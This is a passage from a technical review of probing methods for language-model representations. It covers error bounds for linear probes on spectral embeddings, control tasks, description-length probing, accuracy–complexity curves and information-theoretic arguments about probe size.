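The nth wave in this series accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance of x, which is 61% for the first wave, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. A probe without a penalty on its weights can use a large weight to scale up a wave that has a small amplitude in the embedding, so its error comes only from the waves missing from the embedding.

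Proposition 4 in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* extends this to D dimensions. It assumes translation symmetry on an evenly spaced grid whose edges wrap around, a large number of grid points, and eigenvalues that fall steadily as the waves get faster. If a probe uses the first r principal components, the squared error of the best linear probe, as a share of the variance, satisfies

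ε²(r) ≤ (6/π²) / ((r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2)

V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions, which is 2 for a line and π for a plane. On this grid, ε² equals 1 − R². For large r, the bound falls as r^(−1/D), so doubling the number of components roughly halves the bound for a line but divides it by about 1.4 for a plane. The proof in the appendix gives the same constant for a finite grid with L points on a side, apart from a factor of L²/(L² − 1), which is 1.0001 for L = 101.

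The bound is somewhat loose at small r. The last column gives the exact error, from adding up the missing waves on a very large grid:

| Dimensions | Components | Bound on the error | Exact error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.335 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.123 | 0.110 |

A map takes more components than a timeline because most waves on a plane run diagonally, and diagonal waves contribute nothing to either coordinate. Of the 100 slowest waves on a square grid, only 20 run along an axis. Ten of those are cosines, which also contribute nothing. The other ten give each coordinate five sine waves, the same five that a ring provides in its first ten components. Still, a probe for both coordinates on 100 components has only 202 adjustable numbers and would explain 89% of the variance.

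A ring is also a hard case because its coordinate jumps from 1 to −1 where the ends meet, and smooth waves approximate a jump poorly. Karkada and colleagues also derive the waves for an open timeline on which co-occurrence decays exponentially. If co-occurrence falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over half the timeline's length, their formulas give an R² of 0.95 for a probe on the first component alone and 0.99 for a probe on the first three. On this theory, it is unsurprising that Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could put names in order using a dozen or so components.

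### Years, and a peak in the test error

To test the error law, Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and trained linear probes to predict years between 1900 and 2020 from their embeddings. For each value of r, they ran 100 trials, each with 60 randomly chosen years for training and the rest for testing, and put no penalty on the probe weights.

The training error fell at about the rate in Proposition 4. This is a loose test of the theory, since a timeline doesn't wrap around, and the formulas for an open timeline imply that the error falls faster, roughly with the cube of r. Real embeddings also contain more than the date. The year vectors trace curves with kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia contains so much about those years that they aren't interchangeable with others.

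At r = 60, the training error fell to zero and the test error rose sharply. This is the *interpolation threshold*, which *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (2020) defines as the point where a model can first fit its training data perfectly. With as many weights as training years, there is in general exactly one perfect fit, and it reproduces every irregularity in the data, often with enormous weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the size of the effect in a standard model of linear regression. Label noise with variance s² adds s²γ/(1 − γ) to the test error, where γ is the number of components divided by the number of training examples. For 60 training years, that is s² with 30 components, 9s² with 54 and 59s² with 59. Beyond the threshold, many perfect fits exist. The usual method picks the one with the smallest weights, and the test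 error falls again, so the pattern is called double descent.

A well-chosen ridge penalty removed the peak in the year data. Without one, a curve of score against probe size can have a deep dip that is unrelated to what the activations contain. The dip can also appear when only the number of training examples changes. An unpenalised probe on all the components of Llama-2-7B would score worst with about 4,096 training names, so adding names could lower its score.

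### States, stars and missing months

For places, the evidence is more visual. The 48 contiguous US states aren't evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues made a table in which the entry for two states depends only on the distance between their centres, and computed its leading patterns numerically. They mapped these next to the leading patterns in Wikipedia word embeddings, in Google's text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma, and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. All vary slowly across the country in similar ways. However, they didn't score the similarity, and they set the table's two constants by eye. They also left out Gemma's first component, because it mainly separates states whose names take two tokens, such as New York, from the rest. The direction along which a set of activations varies most may therefore reflect how names are split into tokens.

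Storan and colleagues extend the theory from flat maps to a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two points on a sphere, and slower patterns again have larger eigenvalues, the first three components are the coordinates x, y and z. A linear probe could then predict x, y and z from three components without error, but it would need more components for latitude and longitude. Their test case is the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found that linear probes on the leading components of seven open models could predict where an object lies on the celestial sphere. In six of the models, the best R² on left-out objects was between 0.65 and 0.85. Storan and colleagues found the predicted patterns for a sphere in five of the seven. They then built simple word embeddings from four old astronomy books totalling only 131,000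 tokens. These embeddings also put the objects roughly in their true positions, with an average cosine of 0.55 between predicted and actual directions.

Karkada and colleagues edited the Wikipedia table so that every pair of months appeared to occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, which set those entries to zero. They then computed 1,000-component embeddings for the whole vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They left "May" out when fitting the circle because the word has another meaning. The inner products of the month vectors were also close to the original values of the zeroed entries.

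The information survives because many other words depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Two months that occur with the same seasonal words get similar vectors even if they never appear together. The edit changes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, and it barely affects the seasonal patterns because their large eigenvalues come from all the seasonal words together. A table of just the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

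The same thing probably happens with places. Deleting every sentence that mentions both Lyon and Marseille would do little to separate them if both still occur with "French", "Rhône" and "euros". So showing that the text seldom mentions two places together doesn't rule out word associations as the source of a probe's success.

### What a small probe's success leaves open

When a very small linear probe succeeds, its low capacity is evidence that the structure was already in the vectors, but it doesn't show how much computation produced that structure. Small linear probes also work on the word embeddings in these experiments, which come from a single table of counts, with no layers, no attention and no reading of sentences. Researchers often take a small probe's success as a sign that the network built a map, but the success alone doesn't show this. Barenholtz directly tested the separate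 question of how closely such embeddings can match a language model's score on the same places.

If vectors vary smoothly with position, they do arrange places by location, whatever the cause. But the wave pattern is weak evidence of anything more, because it arises wherever similarity declines with distance. The same problem occurs in genetics, where neighbouring populations tend to have similar gene frequencies. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) describe how this creates periodic shapes in maps of principal components, which complicate the search for traces of particular migrations.

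A probe can also succeed with few components when there is no smooth map. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same theory to trees of categories, where co-occurrence falls with distance along the branches. Later components again add finer distinctions. If place names behave partly like a tree of continents, countries and regions, the leading components will act much like separate country markers, which can be enough for a linear probe.

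The theory has clear limits as an account of language models because its proofs cover only embeddings with one vector per word. A language model has to combine a name's tokens, and it can use the rest of the sentence to decide which of several places the name refers to. Karkada and colleagues show a small example of this use of context in Gemma 2 2B. When the input is only the word "May", the word's vector stays out of line with those of the other months through all the layers. When "May" follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer, a correction that a table of co-occurrences does not explain.

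The theory also covers only the positions of the words, not the space between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. Mentioning a time of day moved a weekday's activation at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days lie 44° to 60° apart. Moving the activation from one day towards the next had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states and isn't a continuous scale of time. A model might not even use its circle to compute. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the same model works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition, using the mechanism it uses for numbers, and converts the sum back into a month in its late layers.

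## Measuring capacity with random labels, description length and accuracy curves

The number of weights is a poor measure of a probe's capacity, so language researchers looked for better ones. They developed the main methods in 2019 and 2020, mostly with grammatical labels such as parts of speech, on models that are now long out of date. The methods are still used, but the best known, the control task, doesn't work when each name appears only once, as in datasets of places and historical figures.

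### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured capacity by giving probes a task that they could solve only by memorising. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word of a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere, and "of" as a plural noun. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and recall its tag.

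Memorising works on the test sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. If s is the share of test words that the probe saw in training, and q is the accuracy of guessing, the highest possible score on the control task is

s + (1 − s)q

Hewitt and Liang then define selectivity as a difference between two test scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

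They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that reads sentences with recurrent networks and gives each word a vector of 1,024 components. The training data came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with hand-checked grammatical labels. The number of weights in this table follows from the form of each probe:

| Probe | Weights (approx.) | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
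|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46,000 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 11,000 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 1,070,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout | 1,070,000 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 11,000 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP probe score almost the same on the real tags. The MLP probe also gets 92.8% of random tags right, so it could have reached most of its real score by memorising a tag for each word, though this doesn't prove that it did. The linear probe is much less able to memorise, so its similar score is better evidence that ELMo's activations contain parts of speech in an accessible form. But it still gets 71.2% of the random tags right, so it also has a lot of capacity.

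Dropout was the usual way of restraining MLP probes at the time. It sets a random selection of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step, so that the probe can't depend on any one of them. Hewitt and Liang were surprised to find that dropout slightly lowered the MLP probe's selectivity. The likely reason is that dropout prevents the kind of overfitting that makes a probe do well on its training data and badly on test data. In the control task, a memorised table of words and tags works just as well on the test data, because the same words come up again. Dropout therefore doesn't discourage memorising the table, and all 1,000 hidden units are available again when the probe is tested.

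A small hidden layer raises selectivity by limiting how many distinctions the probe can make. With ten hidden units, the probe has to reduce every word to ten numbers and work out the tag from those. Ten numbers are enough to separate nouns from verbs and adjectives if the activations already group words that way, but they make it hard to memorize an arbitrary tag for each of thousands of words. Accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.1 points, while accuracy on the random tags fell by 12.2. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, with little loss of accuracy on the real tags, because a grammatical rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of words. A penalty on the weights did too, but only at certain strengths.

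The table shows again that the number of weights is a poor measure of a probe's capacity. The ten-unit MLP has about a quarter as many weights as the full linear probe, yet it learned more of the random tags. A linear probe assigns each tag to a single convex region of activation space (one with no dents or gaps), while even a small MLP can give one tag several separate regions, which helps when words with the same tag are scattered at random.

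Extra capacity can also change the kind of mistakes a probe makes. The MLP probes often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag is singular. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP probes combined two pieces of information in the activation, that the word has a plural ending and that it is part of a name.

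Linear probes aren't always better. On a harder task, finding the word each word depends on grammatically, the closest equivalent of a linear probe reached 89.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6. An MLP with one hidden layer reached 92.3% but scored higher still on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. With a strong penalty on its weights, the MLP still reached 90.5%, with a selectivity of 6.2. Hewitt and Liang conclude that ELMo's activations contain some information about sentence structure that the simpler probe can't extract.

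### What a control score depends on

A control score depends on both the probe and the activations. Hewitt and Liang trained the same linear probe on ELMo's first and second layers. Accuracy was slightly lower on the second layer (96.6% against 97.2%), but selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, which helps the probe predict both real and random tags. On an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was 96.3%, close to the second layer's, but selectivity was only 20.6. From accuracy alone, a researcher might have concluded that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech from training.

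*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested whether control scores depend only on the probe by repeating the control task on a model with random weights. Accuracy dropped substantially for all three kinds of probe it compared. If the probe alone did the memorising, the scores should have stayed about the same. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a probe's control score on one model or layer will hold for another model or layer.

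*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues for using the most accurate probe available and objects that control tasks are unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for a control task is to memorise the tag of every known word and guess the most common tag for every new one. How well a probe does this need not match how well it can learn a real task with rules and exceptions.

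Selectivity is especially hard to interpret when the real label depends only on the word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, including Llama-3.1 8B, in six languages. When the probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, selectivity was usually between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. For a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", linear probes were right 80% to 100% of the time in the early layers, but selectivity stayed near zero at every depth.

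Li and Subramani take this as a sign that the high accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. But finding a word's dictionary form is close to a lookup. A probe that can tell "walked" from every other word can assign it either "walk" or a random label, so its scores on real and random labels will be similar however well the model represents dictionary forms.

Researchers also apply control tasks to languages with few resources, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which gives each word a random part of speech. Researchers sometimes claim too much for these tasks. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports on 591 MLP probes that nearly always had the right answer among their top ten guesses on the training data. On test data, 165 of them did so at least half the time, and the other 426 less than a tenth of the time. An ordinary test score is enough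 to expose those 426 failures, though the paper describes this gap as the problem that control tasks were designed to detect. Control tasks are for the harder case, in which a memorised answer also works on the test data.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a number of bits. Suppose that Alice has a set of activations and their labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label yᵢ a probability of p(yᵢ|aᵢ), where aᵢ is the activation, an efficient code can send the label in

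−log₂ p(yᵢ|aᵢ) bits

A label takes 1 bit to send if the probe assigns it a probability of 50%, 0.32 bits at 80%, and 4.3 bits at 5%. A good probe reduces the number of bits needed to send the labels, but Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to send it to him. Otherwise a probe that had memorised every label would bring the total to zero.

The *online code* accounts for this without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on an untrained probe, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels with no help from the probe, at log₂K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train the probe on that block and get identical weights. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

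L = t₁ log₂K − Σⱼ Σᵢ log₂ pⱼ(yᵢ|aᵢ)

Here pⱼ is the probe trained on the first tⱼ examples, j runs from 1 to S − 1, and i runs over the examples in the next block, from tⱼ + 1 to tⱼ₊₁. Every label after the first block is encoded using a probe that was not trained on it, so memorising old labels doesn't shorten the code for new ones unless the same pattern comes up again. If a probe needs many examples to predict well, its poor predictions in the early blocks lengthen the code. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the data.

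As a small example, let the labels be "north" or "south" of the equator for eight places, in blocks of two, two and four. The first two labels cost 1 bit each. Suppose that the probe trained on them gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next two places, and that the probe trained on all four gives it 0.95 for each of the last four. The total is

2 × 1 + 2 × 0.32 + 4 × 0.074 = 2.9 bits

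compared with 8 bits without a probe. Now replace the labels with coin flips and suppose that the probe is just as confident but right only half the time. The second block costs 1.32 bits per label on average and the last block 2.20, which brings the total to 13.4 bits. A probe that had learned to answer "50%" would have kept it at 8.

For ELMo, Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags with an MLP probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. A code without any probe would take about 5,100 kilobits (thousands of bits) for the labels. With the online code they obtained these lengths:

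| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so selectivity would be negative. This happened because layer 0 vectors identify the word perfectly but contain no information about its context. The random tags still took 75% more bits to encode, because the probe had to see far more examples before it could predict them. On layer 1, real and random tags differed by less than 6 points in accuracy but by a factor of more than five in description length.

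Voita and Titov also used a *variational code*, which counts the cost of the weights directly. Instead of a fixed value, each weight gets a probability distribution, and training minimises

KL(β‖α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ|aᵢ)]

α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. KL(β‖α) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far β has moved from α. The second term is the average cost of the labels under weights drawn from β. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions adds few bits. Training with this objective also removes units that aren't worth their cost. On layer 1, the hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to inputs of 55 and 35 for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The code lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits, close to those of the online code. So a probe that learns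 from few examples and a probe that needs few units both point to a strong regularity in the activations.

Description length also removes some of the arbitrariness of accuracy. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% to 97.48%), while the code lengths always ranked layer 1 first. Across ten sizes of MLP probe, the online code for the real tags on layer 1 stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits. But the code for the random tags ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits, and it was longest for the smallest probes, which couldn't store the whole table of words. So description length still depends on the kind of probe that Alice and Bob agree to use, at least when the labels are hard to learn.

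### Accuracy–complexity curves

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pareto Probing* that no single probe gives the right answer, because choosing the most accurate probe amounts to building a good tagger, and choosing the simplest favors whichever representation makes the task trivial. They therefore train many probes on the same activations and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity.

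They measure the complexity of a linear probe by its weight matrix W. A matrix stretches vectors by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. The *rank* is the number of singular values above zero, and the *nuclear norm* is their sum. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0 has rank 2 and nuclear norm 4. Shrinking the middle value to 0.1 leaves the rank at 2 but lowers the nuclear norm to 3.1. To get probes of different complexity, they minimise

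−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ|aᵢ) + λ‖W‖*

where ‖W‖* is the nuclear norm, and vary λ.

Neither measure works for comparing a linear probe with an MLP, so Pimentel and colleagues also measure memorisation. They shuffle the labels across all the examples, train the probe again, and record its accuracy on the training set, which shows how many arbitrary labels the probe can store. Unlike in a control task, each occurrence of a word can get a different label, and no test data is used.

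A probe is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose that three probes can memorise 10%, 30% and 50% of shuffled labels and score 80%, 90% and 88% on the real task. The 50% probe is not on the frontier, because the 30% probe memorises fewer shuffled labels and is more accurate. Pimentel and colleagues summarise a frontier by its *Pareto hypervolume*, which is the area under it when there are two axes, but they advise against reporting the area without the curve. In this example the area is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.79.

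Pimentel and colleagues used these curves to compare BERT, Google's 2018 transformer, with much cruder ways of representing words. FastText is a static word embedding. A one-hot code is cruder still, since it only marks which word is present and contains nothing about how words resemble each other. With the simplest linear probes, one-hot codes gave better part-of-speech accuracy than BERT. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot codes beat BERT at every value of the nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues call it nonsensical to conclude that one-hot codes contain more grammar, and take the result as proof that simplicity alone is the wrong standard.

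This result arose mostly because a word's identity usually determines its part of speech and because the comparison favoured one-hot codes. Looking up each word's most common tag in the training data gave 86% accuracy in English and 87% in Finnish. In the one-hot condition, Pimentel and colleagues trained a vector for each word along with the probe, while they kept BERT's vectors fixed. The penalty in their formula covers only W, so the trained vectors could learn part of the task without adding to the probe's measured complexity.

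The differences were much clearer on a harder task, in which the probe had to work out the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. In English, the area under the frontier was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot codes, compared with 0.79, 0.75 and 0.70 for parts of speech with the same measure of memorisation. BERT scored highest in four of the five languages and slightly below fastText in Marathi. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose tasks that a probe can't largely solve from word identity.

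Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, looked for a probe with a better frontier. They switched off part of BERT instead of adding an MLP to it. They gave each group of weights a mask that training pushes towards 0 or 1, with a penalty on the number of groups left on, and trained a small output layer at the same time. A binary mask takes one bit to send, whereas they allowed between 1 and 32 bits for each MLP weight, which is a real number.

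One mask for each of 72 large weight matrices takes only 72 bits in total. That was enough for high accuracy on parts of speech and sentence structure, while the MLP's accuracy fell steeply at around 20,000 bits. The pruned networks were more accurate than the MLP at every level of complexity. With finer masks, they scored 86.9 on sentence structure, compared with 76.7 for the MLP. Cao and colleagues then repeated the test on a BERT with random weights, where a good probe should score low. At finding the names of people, places and organisations, the pruned network scored 30.8 and the MLP 53.3. On parts of speech, though, the pruned network scored slightly higher than the MLP on the random model too.

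The figure of 72 bits excludes the output layer, which both methods share. Unlike an ordinary probe, pruning changes the computation that produces the activations. Its success shows that the model contains weights that can do the task once the other weights are turned off, but not that the intact model's activations contain the answer in an accessible form.

### Why random labels fail for places

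Control tasks rely on words that appear in both the training and test data. In Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset each place appears only once, so no test place is in the training data, and the share s in the formula for the highest control score is zero. If each place gets random coordinates, a probe can memorise all the training coordinates and still have no information about the test ones. Its test R² will be zero or negative however powerful it is, so subtracting this from the R² for the real coordinates doesn't measure how much the probe could memorise.

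Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) had this problem with word statistics in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They trained linear probes on two Pythia models to predict, for example, how common a token is or how likely it is to follow the previous one. They put each token or token sequence in either the training data or the test data, but not both, and gave each a random value for the control task. The control R² was negative throughout, so selectivity was higher than the real score, and on some tasks it was above 1, the R² of a perfect probe. For several tasks, the selectivity curve over the course of training was almost the same as the real score's curve, but shifted vertically.

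In this situation, selectivity can even be higher for a probe with more capacity. An unpenalised linear probe with d weights, trained on n random labels, has an expected R² on new examples of about −γ/(1 − γ), where γ = d/n. With 8,192 weights and 39,585 places, that is −0.26. If the probe scored 0.90 on the real coordinates, its selectivity would be 1.16. A probe on 300 principal components with the same real score would have a selectivity of 0.91, although it can memorise far less. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes this effect by raising the control score to about zero, as in Wu and colleagues' test with shuffled city coordinates. Selectivity is then about equal to the real R².

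The same problem affects a score designed for geography. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the coordinates among places ten times, averages the resulting error, and reports

PER = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

PER stands for probe error reduction. If the error is the mean squared error on new places and the control probe does only as well as predicting the mean, PER equals R². If the control probe overfits, PER is higher than R².

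Shuffling coordinates is still a useful check for mistakes, though it doesn't measure capacity. If a probe predicts shuffled coordinates on test data better than chance, some test places are probably also in the training data, perhaps because a place appears under two names with the same label.

### Measuring memorisation on the training set

For names that appear only once, the score on shuffled labels is informative if it comes from the training set, as in Pimentel and colleagues' measure. *Grounding Natural Language Instructions* (2021), which studies whether models represent where a button or menu is on a screen, similarly compares a probe's error on the real test set with its error on a training set with random labels. The training score on random labels is sensitive to the probe's size. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), with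 ten possible labels, a probe with a large enough hidden layer recovered many more random labels than one without a hidden layer.

For a ridge probe, the result can even come from a formula, with no need for training on shuffled labels. Let s₁, s₂, … be the singular values of the matrix of training activations A, after subtracting the mean of each column, and let

hᵢ = sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + λ)

Each hᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and shows how freely the probe can use one direction of the activations. It follows from the ridge solution that the expected training R² on random labels is about

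(1/n) Σᵢ (2hᵢ − hᵢ²)

Without a penalty, every hᵢ is 1 and the formula gives d/n, or 0.21 for 8,192 weights and 39,585 places. If the penalty leaves hᵢ at 0.9 in 1,000 directions and lowers it to 0.05 in the other 7,192, the expected score falls to 0.04, so the probe can memorise only a fifth as much with the same number of weights.

The penalty λ has to be the same as for the real coordinates. If the researcher chooses λ again by cross-validation on the shuffled labels, the best value is very large, since there is nothing to learn, and the probe will seem to have no capacity. There is no such formula for an MLP probe, so the researcher has to train it on shuffled coordinates with the same settings and number of training steps.

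Training-set memorisation can also serve as the measure of complexity in an accuracy–complexity curve for coordinates. Rank is unsuitable because a linear probe for latitude and longitude has a weight matrix with only two rows, so its rank is never more than 2. Barenholtz's two probes on Llama-2-7B already give two points on such a curve. Both could be on the frontier, but the full probe has about fourteen times the 300-component probe's capacity to memorise, and its R² is 0.01 or 0.02 higher.

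Description length carries over more easily, since the online code always predicts labels that the probe hasn't seen. Coordinates are continuous, so Alice has to send them to some fixed precision, and the probe has to give a spread as well as a prediction. If the errors are roughly normal, a probe saves about

½ log₂(1 / (1 − R²))

bits per coordinate compared with always predicting the mean. For Llama-2-70B, this is 1.75 bits for the linear probe's R² of 0.911 and 1.88 bits for the MLP probe's 0.926. Over 39,585 places with two coordinates each, the MLP probe would save about 10,500 bits more. It has two million more parameters, so the gain would not come close to paying for them at even one bit each. This count is too harsh on the MLP, because Voita and Titov's pruned probes show that many weights cost almost nothing to send. An online code would settle the matter, as long as the researcher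 chooses a new penalty for each block. Otherwise the linear probe's predictions would suffer badly in any block where the number of training places is close to the number of components.

### Random coordinates for whole countries

Even a probe that can memorise only a few individual places could rely on separate country markers instead of a map. Assigning random labels to countries instead of places can test for this. The design below is an inference from Hewitt and Liang's method, not a published experiment.

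The researcher replaces each place's coordinates with the average coordinates of its country and trains a probe on these. For the control, they shuffle the averages among the countries, so that every place in France might get the average coordinates of Peru. The training and test data both contain places from each country. Countries correspond to words in the original control task, and individual places correspond to occurrences of those words. A probe that can identify a new place's country can predict the assigned coordinates in both cases, although only the true averages reflect where the countries are.

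If the probe does equally well on both, it has enough capacity to attach arbitrary positions to countries, and its success on real coordinates is no evidence of a map. If it does much better on the true averages, the activations must put countries in an order related to geography. (They could still do so because neighbouring countries share languages or appear in the same texts.)

The size of the probe matters here because there are only about 200 countries. A linear probe with thousands of weights could give each country any position, if the activations distinguish the countries clearly enough. It might then score highly on both the true and the shuffled positions, and the test would not settle the question. With ten principal components, a linear probe could explain only about 5% of the variance of the shuffled positions on average, if the countries had equal numbers of places, so a high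 score on the true averages could not come from a lookup table. The same design works for dates, with a random year for each musician or author, but only if works by the same person appear in both the training data and the test data. Gurnee and Tegmark deliberately put each person's works in only one of the two.

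## The case for larger probes and its limits

Control tasks, description length and accuracy curves all treat a probe's capacity as a drawback. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects that premise and argues that a probe should measure how much information the activations contain about a label, and that the most accurate probe measures this best, however large it is. The argument is valid, but it has the awkward consequence that a trained network, an untrained one and the original text all contain the same amount of information about the label.

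### Probing as a measurement of mutual information

Call the label Y and the activation Z. The mutual information between them is

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, the average number of bits needed to specify its value. H(Y|Z) is the average number of bits someone still needs if they have the activation and make perfect use of it.

Nobody knows the true relationship between activations and labels, so a researcher can't compute H(Y|Z) directly. But any probe sets an upper limit on it. If the probe gives label y a probability of q(y|z), its average cost in bits on new examples is

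E[−log₂ q(y|z)] = H(Y|Z) + KL

where KL is the divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. Since KL is never negative,

I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log₂ q(y|z)]

Suppose that places fall into four equally common regions, so H(Y) is 2 bits. A probe with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.8 bits shows that the activations contain at least 1.2 bits about the region. If a larger probe lowers the loss to 0.3 bits, they contain at least 1.7. Both lower bounds are correct, but the second is closer to the full amount, and restricting the probe can only make the estimate worse.

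Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode a property or only that the probe has learned the task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* calls this a false dichotomy, because a probe can't learn to predict the labels of new examples unless the activations contain information about those labels. It also argues that memorisation is not a problem, since it is part of how people learn the words of a language.

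### Why every network gets the same answer

The trouble comes from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that computing on data can't add information about anything else. An activation is a function of the input text X, so

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

For the other direction, the paper assumes that no two inputs produce exactly the same vector. This assumption is mild, because there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors. The text is then also a function of the vectors, and could be recovered from them with unlimited computing power. The same inequality therefore gives I(Y; X) ≤ I(Y; Z), so the two amounts must be equal.

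The paper states this result for BERT, but its proof doesn't depend on BERT or on training. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer with random weights also keeps different inputs distinct, with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. Such a network contains as much information about Lyon's latitude as Llama-2 does, because both preserve the name. The earlier paper concludes that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language but nothing about the representation.

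Real probes are imperfect, and the paper's own experiments show how much this matters. The paper compares a multilingual BERT with fastText in eleven languages, using the best of 50 MLP probes of different depths and sizes for each estimate. In theory, a word can be recovered from its BERT vector, so that vector contains at least as much information about the word's part of speech as the fastText vector does. But the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower, out of 3.03 bits of entropy. On labelling the grammatical relation between two words, a task that depends more on context, BERT's estimate was higher in all eleven languages, by at most 12% of the entropy.

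The true difference in mutual information cannot be negative. The estimated difference was negative because the probes had too little data to learn to extract from BERT what fastText supplies directly. Even the best of 50 large probes therefore partly measured how hard the information was to extract. The paper acknowledges this and calls for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but does not offer one.

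### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a definition that can fill this role. They first fix a *predictive family* V, the set of functions that a predictor may use, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about the label is the lowest average cost that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of E[−log f(y|z)]

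(Strictly, this is an infimum, since there may be no single best member.) H_V(Y) is the lowest cost without the activation. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

The family V must include predictors that ignore the activation, as a probe does when its weights are zero, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. The argument for the largest probe therefore applies to one extreme choice of V.

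For linear probes, usable information is R² in different units. Let the probe predict a normal distribution with its centre at ŷ and a fixed variance of ½. The negative natural logarithm of its density is (y − ŷ)² plus a constant. Without the activation, the best prediction is the mean, and the average cost is the variance of Y plus that constant. With the activation, it is the variance that the best linear probe leaves unexplained, plus the same constant. Subtracting gives

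I_V(Z → Y) = R² × Var(Y)

Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for linear and MLP probes estimate how much information about location each family of probes can use, and neither score is the "real" amount.

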